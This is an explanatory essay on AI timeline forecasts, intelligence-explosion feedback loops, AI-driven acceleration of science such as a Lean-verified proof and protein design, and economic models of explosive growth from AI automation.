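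The main reason for the April change was that time horizons had grown faster than expected. The original model used time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive, which made it very sensitive to the shape of the trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one of the original model's 33 inputs, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, could move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model uses eight inputs.

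In August, the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them twice as fast, the speed-up is 2 and the gain over working without AI is 1. Kokotajlo assumed that the speed-up was then 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20:

months to go = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

This gives May 2028. Raising the final speed-up from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months, but the other two inputs matter much more. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, the date moves to November 2027. If the current speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves to spring 2030.

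A third method used the growth of AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. Its members concede that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland looked at the results of the simple programming model before choosing his inputs for it.

### What changed in November 2026

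The November revision starts from METR's central guesses about Anthropic, which imply that AI speeds up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries several ways of extrapolating from the new evidence.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
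|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

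All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development much.

The methods agree partly because most of them rely on data from the same company over the same short period. The earliest date also comes from the least likely few percent of simulations in a model that had just made a large error. When the forecasters kept only the runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the model gave a later date, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of the other runs.

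The 1.7-fold speed-up is the most important assumption. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold. If AI still accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.2-fold. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, so a result at the low end of METR's range would have given him little reason to change his dates. If the pace had tripled, AI's contribution would be about 2.1-fold.

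Others drew weaker conclusions from the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. Zvi also thinks forecasters should have revised their estimates months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even most people who worry about an AI takeover expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away, not a few months.

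### How long it might last

The forecasters' new dates suggest a short takeoff. They think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than experts at everything will arrive before 2028, so they think the step between the two could easily take less than a year. They also cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives within about a year, but only if software can drive an intelligence explosion without more chips.

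Christiano's estimate is similar. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano's view in September 2026 was that full automation could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than there had been in the nearly ten years since the transformer. He said the evidence was uncertain, and that progress this fast would require AI to overcome both diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

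The AI Futures Project has adjusted its estimates of takeoff length in both directions. In August, it updated its forecasting model to include the time needed to train new AIs, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspected the model still missed steps that have to happen in sequence, so he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations. But the model also leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. Halstead thinks including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he capped takeoff length at two, five or ten years in most simulations.

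None of this settles how research would progress with plentiful labour and scarce chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his picture of the future. He thinks an intelligence explosion might fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". He also thinks the AI Futures Project has done some of the best work on the question but has little confidence in its own answer.

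### Months-long projects by 2028

A much simpler forecast extends the trend in time horizons. The starting point is Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with horizons of 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. There are 26 months from then to June 2028, so the horizon in that month would be

horizon in June 2028 = horizon in April 2026 × 2^(26 / doubling time in months)

The table converts the results to working time, with 2,000 hours in a year.

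| Doubling time | 80% success | 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4 months | 1.7 months | 9.4 months |
| 5.5 months | 2 weeks | 2.8 months |

If the length of project that AI can complete with 80% reliability doubles every three months, it will exceed seven months by the middle of 2028. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the doubling time was 4 months and Lifland's was 4.5, both down from 5.5. An error in the starting length matters less than an error in the doubling time, because if the true starting length is half the estimate, every later result is delayed by only one doubling.

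*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, which Redwood Research published in 2025, described AI as unlikely to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Reaching that level by then from the April 2026 figure would require task length to double about every 3.7 months, slightly faster than Kokotajlo's estimate.

The trend could break if computing power grew more slowly. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of it around 2028, and thinks this could slow progress more than people assume if better algorithms have depended on more chips. He also thinks AI might struggle to keep learning during a long project. Today's systems work around this with written notes, which might not be enough for a job that lasts months.

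Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate research. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the horizon needed for an automated coder was three years of work at 80% success. He lowered it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one year in the spring of 2029, 37 months after April 2026. Reaching one year would take about 25 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and about 57 months if each took 10% longer.

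### What the companies are aiming for

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman said in October 2025 that the company might completely fail to reach this internal goal. By November 2026, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards a model that can advance both deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI behave as intended. Such a system could be a superb researcher but unable to do many other jobs, so it would not have to be AGI.

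Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers it unlikely to come true. It also criticises Anthropic for not making precise intermediate predictions, which would have let people check early on whether the date was realistic.

Predicted dates for AGI are hard to compare because definitions vary widely. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. By that definition, AGI could arrive before or after OpenAI's automated researcher, and either could exist for years before most companies used it.

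### How past forecasts have held up

Forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. The speed-up METR found surprised the AI Futures Project, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. The dates Davidson gave in 2023 and Christiano gave earlier now look much too late.

For most of its first year and a half, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. At the end of September 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found the scenario's predictions for that summer mostly correct but about a month early. By April 2026, the scenario's team judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by August at 70 to 90%.

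Kokotajlo also uses this pace to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. His figures imply that the scenario reaches one about 20 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the real world would take 27 months and get there in mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 33 months, until early 2028. This assumes that a single number can describe the pace of progress, but some things have moved much faster than others. According to Second Thoughts, the leading companies' revenue was 80% of the predicted level in an earlier grading and has since exceeded it.

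The scenario has China concentrating its AI projects and giving high priority to computing power by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project thinks it would have heard if that had happened. The scenario predicted that Chinese models would trail by six months, which is close to the measured gap of about seven. It was probably too early on security. By mid-2026, its fictional company is secure against criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders. The AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the same security level, because they are not yet secure against AI agents, though they might rate higher if only the protection of model weights counted. The scenario's largest numerical error was on public attention to AI. The survey chosen to measure it showed no increase, but the forecasters believe that attention has grown and that they chose a poor measure.

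The forecasters' estimate of how much AI speeds up research has changed the most. In the earlier grading, they put the speed-up at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November, after METR's report, they concluded that it was five months ahead of schedule. Some of the change reflects real progress in the months between, and some reflects better evidence about the speed-up, which they had previously estimated from surveys and guesses.

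## From better AI to faster science and technology

METR and the AI Futures Project estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, where the experiments run on the same kind of chips as the AI systems doing the research. By contrast, a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and an engineer has to build a machine before testing it. AI could therefore improve very quickly while medicine, energy and manufacturing change much more slowly.

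### Karnofsky's automated scientists

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that all of science could speed up. His *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), a hypothetical AI technology that could do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many specialised ones. Like the automated researcher that OpenAI wants to build, it would not have to be AGI.

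Karnofsky argues that a shortage of minds limits innovation. Better technology lets each scientist do more, but the number of scientists grows slowly no matter what they discover. Computers help, but every project still needs some human work, so the number of people limits the pace. If AI could do all the work, discoveries could also enlarge the scientific workforce, as they would in automated AI research. Karnofsky thinks this could cause explosive progress even if the AI never became smarter than people.

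80,000 Hours estimates that the world has about 10 million scientists. Adding 270 million AI workers as productive as human scientists would multiply that workforce by 28. So far, AI has had a much smaller effect on science. In one comparison cited by 80,000 Hours, scientists who used AI in 2024 published about 30% more papers than similar scientists who did not, though it is easier to publish more papers than to make more discoveries.

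In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky also discusses what he considers the weakest point of the argument, and accepts that automating 99% of the work might not be enough. AI might design experiments without being able to run them, or run them and then have to wait for regulators. The steps that AI cannot shorten are often the slow ones. By Amdahl's law, if 30% of a project is spent waiting for results and AI cannot shorten the wait, the project can go at most about 3.3 times as fast.

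Karnofsky replies that AI would not have to automate all of science. Developing better computers, solar panels, space probes, and robots for mining and manufacturing might be enough. These could supply the energy, materials and computing power to build more of themselves. He concedes that he has not shown how AI would speed up each step, including the time spent waiting.

### Amodei's compressed century

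Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, attempted this for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He assumes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run.

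Amodei then asks how much extra intelligence would help, given everything else that research needs. A field that is short of data may gain little from cleverer scientists, just as an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. He thinks biology would gain a lot. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.

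He gives several reasons to think that better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Many also began as small projects that few people thought promising. Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

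Amodei predicts from this that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The evidence comes from successful discoveries, which don't show how many equally clever projects failed. The tenfold figure also assumes that the rest of biology speeds up as much. If the major discoveries account for half of all progress and only they speed up tenfold, the field moves 5.5 times as fast, and a decade brings 55 years of progress.

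Some of Amodei's specific predictions go beyond this. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year and suggests that AI could cut them by 95% or more. At 2% a year, a century of progress would cut them by 87%, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. But he says that his list of predictions isn't based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

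Others think Amodei expects too little of AI. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says he thinks AI probably will build better AI, but that beyond some point other factors will limit science and further gains in intelligence will help it less.

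### Software, chip design and chip production

Computer chips were on Karnofsky's short list because they are both a product of research and an input to AI. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | Experiments and training runs, which take from hours to months |
| Chip design | The computing power of each chip | Manufacturing the new design, which takes months, or years if it needs a new process |
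| Chip production | The number of chips | Building factories, machines and power supplies, which takes years |

The software loop is the fastest, and the other two raise the limit that a fixed stock of chips sets on it. Better hardware can also make use of algorithms that were of little value before. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a deliberately extreme model:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

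Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. Raising *A* further has no effect. But if *A* is already above 200 when the company doubles its training compute, capability jumps to 40,000. A software explosion could therefore end with many good ideas that can't improve capability until the company has bigger computers.

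The historical evidence for the chip design loop is stronger than for the software loop. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. Dividing one growth rate by the other, as researchers do to estimate *r* for software, gives

ln 1,000,000 / ln 18 ≈ 4.8

The central estimates for AI software were 1.2 to 1.9. The chip figure covers decades in which engineers kept shrinking transistors, which cannot continue forever. Amodei points out that chips become unreliable if transistors are too dense.

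Chip production depends on money as well as research. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading companies have increased their computing power by 3 to 4 times a year and their revenue by 4 to 5 times, so each expansion has brought in more than enough money to pay for another of equal size. But part of that revenue came from better algorithms, and adding chips to run the same models might not have raised revenue as much.

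The loops can also accelerate progress together when none is strong enough to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model adds the strength of the software loop to the strengths of the loops that run through revenue and new inputs, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. Their most generous survey figure put the software loop at 0.56, so the other loops would have to add more than 0.44. Nobody has good estimates of those loops' strengths, and any acceleration that depended on them could not start until the new chips arrived.

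The physical loops need robots as well as chips. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots, an intelligence explosion would stall once people had all the advice they could use and another chip earned less than it cost. Car factories make about 90 million cars a year and might make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots if companies converted them. Robots could then build factories, power plants and more robots. The limits are far off, since 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion robots as efficient as a human body. The pace would depend on how quickly robots and factories could reproduce the whole chain of production. Nobody knows the minimum time this would take, though fruit flies, which also make copies of themselves, need only about a week.

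### Narrow and broad abilities

AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that improve algorithms "narrow" and those that raise economic output "broad". Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the loop can accelerate even if the broad ones barely improve.

How fast broad abilities improve depends on how much of the progress in algorithms reaches them:

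growth of broad abilities = pass-through × growth of algorithmic efficiency

The pass-through is the percentage gain in broad abilities from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 15% but the pass-through falls by 19%. The growth rate of broad abilities is then multiplied by 1.15 × 0.81, or about 0.93, with each doubling. After ten doublings, efficiency is growing about four times as fast as at the start, but broad abilities are growing only about half as fast, so people outside the laboratories would see a slowdown during an intelligence explosion.

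Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because rapid progress is most likely on tasks that are easy to check. Mathematics and most programming are also easy to check, so even a narrow acceleration would probably speed them up along with AI research. Narrow progress could also spread to other work. An AI trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover how to learn from very few examples while in use, which would help with almost any job.

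### A proof and 322 proteins

The mathematical results of 2026 fit the narrow pattern well. On November 20, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, steering the search while Claude developed the arguments. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

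The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, using several independent checking programs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo drafted without AI. He had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it.

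Checking the proof has been much faster than understanding it. The mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. That matters more to people hoping to learn a new method than to a machine that can build on any verified result. According to Understanding AI, a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. It also notes that the mathematical work resembles the optimisation that improves AI models. If so, the narrow loop would benefit first.

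Biology has moved more slowly than fields such as mathematics and physics. In December 2025, Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* attributed the gap to biology's dependence on laboratory work. A test OpenAI published four days after the Riemann announcement gives an idea of the difference. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code, a job for which scientists normally use specialised biology models.

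Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to them. A specialised model turned the shapes into sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. Of these, 18 attached to an immune protein called IL-17A and only one to TrkA.

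The software had selected these designs as promising, but almost nine in ten failed, so it could not replace the test. An 11% success rate is still useful because a laboratory can test many designs at once. At that rate, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time. The same rate would be ruinous in clinical trials, where each attempt takes years. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a drug, which must also work in cells, animals and people without doing harm.

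The models did better when they started from something known. When OpenAI asked for new sequences for small proteins that already attached to a target, 75 of 88 designs worked for one target, 26 of 42 for another and 8 of 59 for a third. When the models redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that grip their target, 128 of 182 designs worked. For three entirely new shapes, 14 of 107 worked.

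These results are some evidence that general models are gaining broader abilities. The evidence would be weaker if the models were repeating proteins from their training data. Some scientists suspect they were, according to *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, UA.News' summary of a report in Nature. OpenAI responds that for one new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed in 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching. UA.News also describes an independent test on little-known bacterial proteins, where memorised examples should help less. Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of these proteins better than specialised models did. But OpenAI's models remained clearly worse than specialised tools at predicting a protein's complete structure, and Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, says key stages still need such tools.

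### Experiments, trials and the speed of the world

Cells take time to divide and animals take time to age, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a treatment needs eight rounds of experiments, each taking six months and building on the last. The work will take at least four years however intelligent the researchers are, but a hundred teams could develop a hundred treatments in that time. This is why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years of progress happening in a single year.

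Running a hundred projects in parallel takes about a hundred times the laboratory space, animals and equipment of one project, and software cannot supply these. AI could reduce that need by choosing experiments better. If it learned enough from each round of experiments to need four rounds instead of eight, developing the treatment would take two years and use half the resources.

Simulation could save more time, since a computer can run a thousand tests while a cell culture grows. Amodei hopes for cell models, animal models or simulations good enough to predict what a drug will do in people. There is little evidence for this so far. OpenAI warns in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores lead to more useful proteins.

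Some systems are also hard for anyone to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days. In other fields, the data may not exist. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might do little better until somebody built a bigger accelerator, though it could help build one sooner.

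Clinical trials look like the firmest limit, but their length depends partly on how well the drugs work. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting a benefit that small takes a very large study. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. Better drugs would therefore get through the same system faster, but it would still take many patients to find rare harms and many years to find delayed ones.

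The newsletter Technologik is more sceptical about getting around such obstacles. Its *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* imagines someone telling an AI to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. AI companies hire other AI companies to build data centres, mines and a fusion reactor, and 99.9% of the economic activity happens without people. But the cure still has to work in human bodies, and the builders still need land, permits and grid connections. Technologik accepts that AI may find new ways around these limits, as Indian drug makers did in the 1990s with much cheaper manufacturing methods, but points out that those methods took years to reshape the industry.

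Research on ageing combines most of these difficulties. Amodei thinks AI could help double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but admits that scientists might achieve this within a decade without knowing it, because nobody would yet have lived that long. To make progress faster than people age, scientists would need a measurement that reliably shows within months whether a treatment slows ageing, and they would have to check it against people who had grown old.

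## What a takeoff would do to economic growth

Discoveries raise living standards only when people build and use what comes of them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) notes that growth in the United States has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electrification, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. Some economists think AI could raise the growth rate tenfold or more. Most expect far less, and many have treated such rapid growth as a minor curiosity in growth theory.

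Explosive growth usually means growth above 30% a year. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count a year as explosive if world output exceeds its highest previous level by more than 30%, so a rebound from a disaster does not qualify.

| Annual growth | Time for output to double | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 11 times |
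| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 times |

### When output can buy workers

A company that doubles its machines but not its staff gets less than twice the output. In a standard model where labour has a weight of 70% in production, doubling the machines raises output by only 23%. Because an economy can use its output to make more machines but not more people, growth from investment alone gradually stops.

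If AI could do people's jobs, an economy could use its output to buy more workers as well as more machines. Doubling both would double output, which would pay for the next doubling. The speed of growth would depend on how much of its output the economy saves and how much an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at $15,000. They divide the 3 × 10²² operations that a human brain may perform in a year by the 2 × 10¹⁸ that a dollar's worth of AI hardware could perform in 2023. At that price, an economy that saves 20% of its output would grow by 30% a year, even without technological progress. Western countries have historically saved about 20%, and several East Asian countries have saved more.

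In the same model, growth falls by more than a third each time the cost of an AI worker doubles, and at $150,000 a worker it would be only about 6% a year. The low estimate of that cost assumes that AI software uses computing as efficiently as a brain does. It also covers only computing and electricity, although many jobs need a body. On the other hand, the model assumes that hardware never gets cheaper.

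New technology adds a second loop. For AI software, the central estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, are above 1. For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of 0.32, which means that doubling all past research raises productivity by about 25%. Research alone could not sustain an acceleration at that rate. But the gains from research add to the gains from buying more machines and workers, and growth accelerates if

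b + r > 1

where *b* is the percentage rise in output from 1% more of every input that money can multiply. Today that means machines, so *b* is about 0.3 and the sum is 0.62. If AI could replace workers throughout the economy, *b* would be close to 1 and the sum about 1.32. Any value of *b* above 0.68 would be enough.

In their survey of the field, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

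Something like this loop may have operated for most of history, as better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas. The loop stopped around 1900, when population growth no longer kept up with rising output. The theory also fits the slowdown in world economic growth in the later twentieth century, when population growth fell, though the data for earlier periods are unreliable.

Growth could also surge without a lasting feedback loop. If AI took over most work within eight years and raised output tenfold, growth would average 33% a year over that period and then subside.

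Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They examined nine objections and found none decisive. Regulation could prevent it, but probably only if countries cooperated for a long time despite each having strong reasons to defect. Land, energy or other inputs that are slow to expand could also hold growth back, but they say critics rarely calculate by how much. They are cautious partly because economists have tested growth models only on economies growing at ordinary rates.

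### How much automation it would take

Automating part of an economy can be enough to start such a loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, including software and computer hardware. Better chips make software research more productive, better software helps chip designers, and both help the other sectors. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

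In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain summary of their work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would only double the long-run growth rate, so most of the effect comes from the last few percentage points before the threshold. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because hardware research has had unusually high returns. In their fastest illustration, AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, and output reaches infinity within six years.

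Crossing the threshold need not look like an explosion at first. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a simple equation for an economy above it:

dY/dt = g · Y^Φ

Here *Y* is output, which starts at 1, *g* is the initial growth rate, and Φ (phi) measures how strongly output feeds back into its own growth. If Φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with output, and output reaches infinity after 1/((Φ−1)g) years. The table uses an initial growth rate of 2% a year.

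| Φ | Growth reaches 4% | Growth reaches 30% | Output reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | after 250 years | after 467 years | after 500 years |
| 1.5 | after 50 years | after 93 years | after 100 years |
| 2 | after 25 years | after 47 years | after 50 years |
| 3 | after 12.5 years | after 23 years | after 25 years |

The growth rate takes half the time until output becomes infinite to double, and it passes 30% only in the last fifteenth of that time. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that an economy close to the threshold may take many decades to reach explosive growth. Its growth statistics could look normal to everyone alive even though it was already on an explosive path.

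The 13% figure depends on an assumption that Davidson and colleagues state openly. Their main model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1, so more AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. This doesn't seem to match real economies because, as Jones and Tonetti point out, it implies that doing even one task infinitely well would make output infinite.

### Weak links

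Computers are a counterexample. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers do some tasks very fast, but people still have to decide which calculation to run or which hypothesis to test. Jones calls the slow tasks weak links and thinks they will delay the large gains from AI until machines can do the vast majority of them. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay asks whether anyone in 1970 who foresaw the fall in the price of computing would have predicted another half-century of 2% growth.

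Suppose a product takes two equally expensive tasks, design and assembly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If each task starts at a level of 1, output is

output = 2 / (1/design + 1/assembly)

Making design ten times as productive raises output by 82%. Making it infinitely productive only doubles output, because assembly hasn't changed. If design and assembly both become ten times as productive, output rises tenfold.

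Jones and Tonetti derive a general version. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Work that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
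| Cognitive work, a third of costs | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Free and unlimited software would make the economy about 1 to 2% larger at the two lower elasticities. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive labour would add 19%. Spread over ten years, that gain would raise annual growth from 2% to almost 4%.

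The 19% is probably too low, because in this calculation the people who used to do cognitive work do nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as useful there as the inputs already in place, those tasks would have 50% more resources. Output would then rise by 78%, and growth over the ten years would be closer to 8% a year. Not every accountant can become an electrician, so the actual rise in output should be between 19% and 78%. The calculation also leaves out any inventions that unlimited cognitive labour might lead to.

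### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti include invention in a second model, where automation produces ideas that allow more automation. They base it on the history of American business. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list an industry's essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement". By this estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

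Most U.S. productivity growth since 1950 came from giving machines new tasks. If machines had kept improving, but only at the tasks already automated in 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of that growth. The figure drops to 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, but in both cases, improving machines at tasks they already do adds less and less to productivity.

These estimates are also evidence against a threshold as low as 13%. Between 2000 and 2023, machines took over almost a third of the tasks that people still did, and growth did not speed up. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks between tasks matter, but argue that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the drag from the ones that remain.

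Jones and Tonetti simulate two speeds of automation. If automation continues as it has in business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. The feedback in this case is just below the threshold, with a Φ of 0.95. Growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but only after far more than a century.

In the other case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk in May 2026, Jones showed newer results in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The simulation has the economy growing more than 4% a year in 2020, about twice the real rate, so it is better suited to showing how weak links slow an explosion than to predicting when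 one would happen.

Some critics think even the fast case is too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he or she expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to weak links. Many people in the AI industry expect a large effect within years, while an economist's model may project output only 4% higher by 2040.

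The speed of automation matters as much as σ. In the fast simulation, machines at first take over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 1.7% in the slow one. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI did from a high-level prompt rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, so AI took over about a quarter of the remaining human work in five months. That was one kind of computer work at one company, but if automation spread through the economy at anything like that pace, a model calibrated to the history of computers would greatly underestimate its speed. Care work, construction and repairs are less likely to be automated that quickly, and the longer they lag, the closer the outcome will be to the one Jones expects.

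If people always had to do some essential tasks, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

### Ordinary work or research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will add more to the economy by automating ordinary work than by advancing science. AI companies often present science as the main economic benefit. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Erdil and Barnett attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private research and development. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

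The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour adds about 0.6% to output, roughly five times as much as 1% more research. Even if research caused all growth in productivity, 1% more research would add 0.3%, half the effect of labour.

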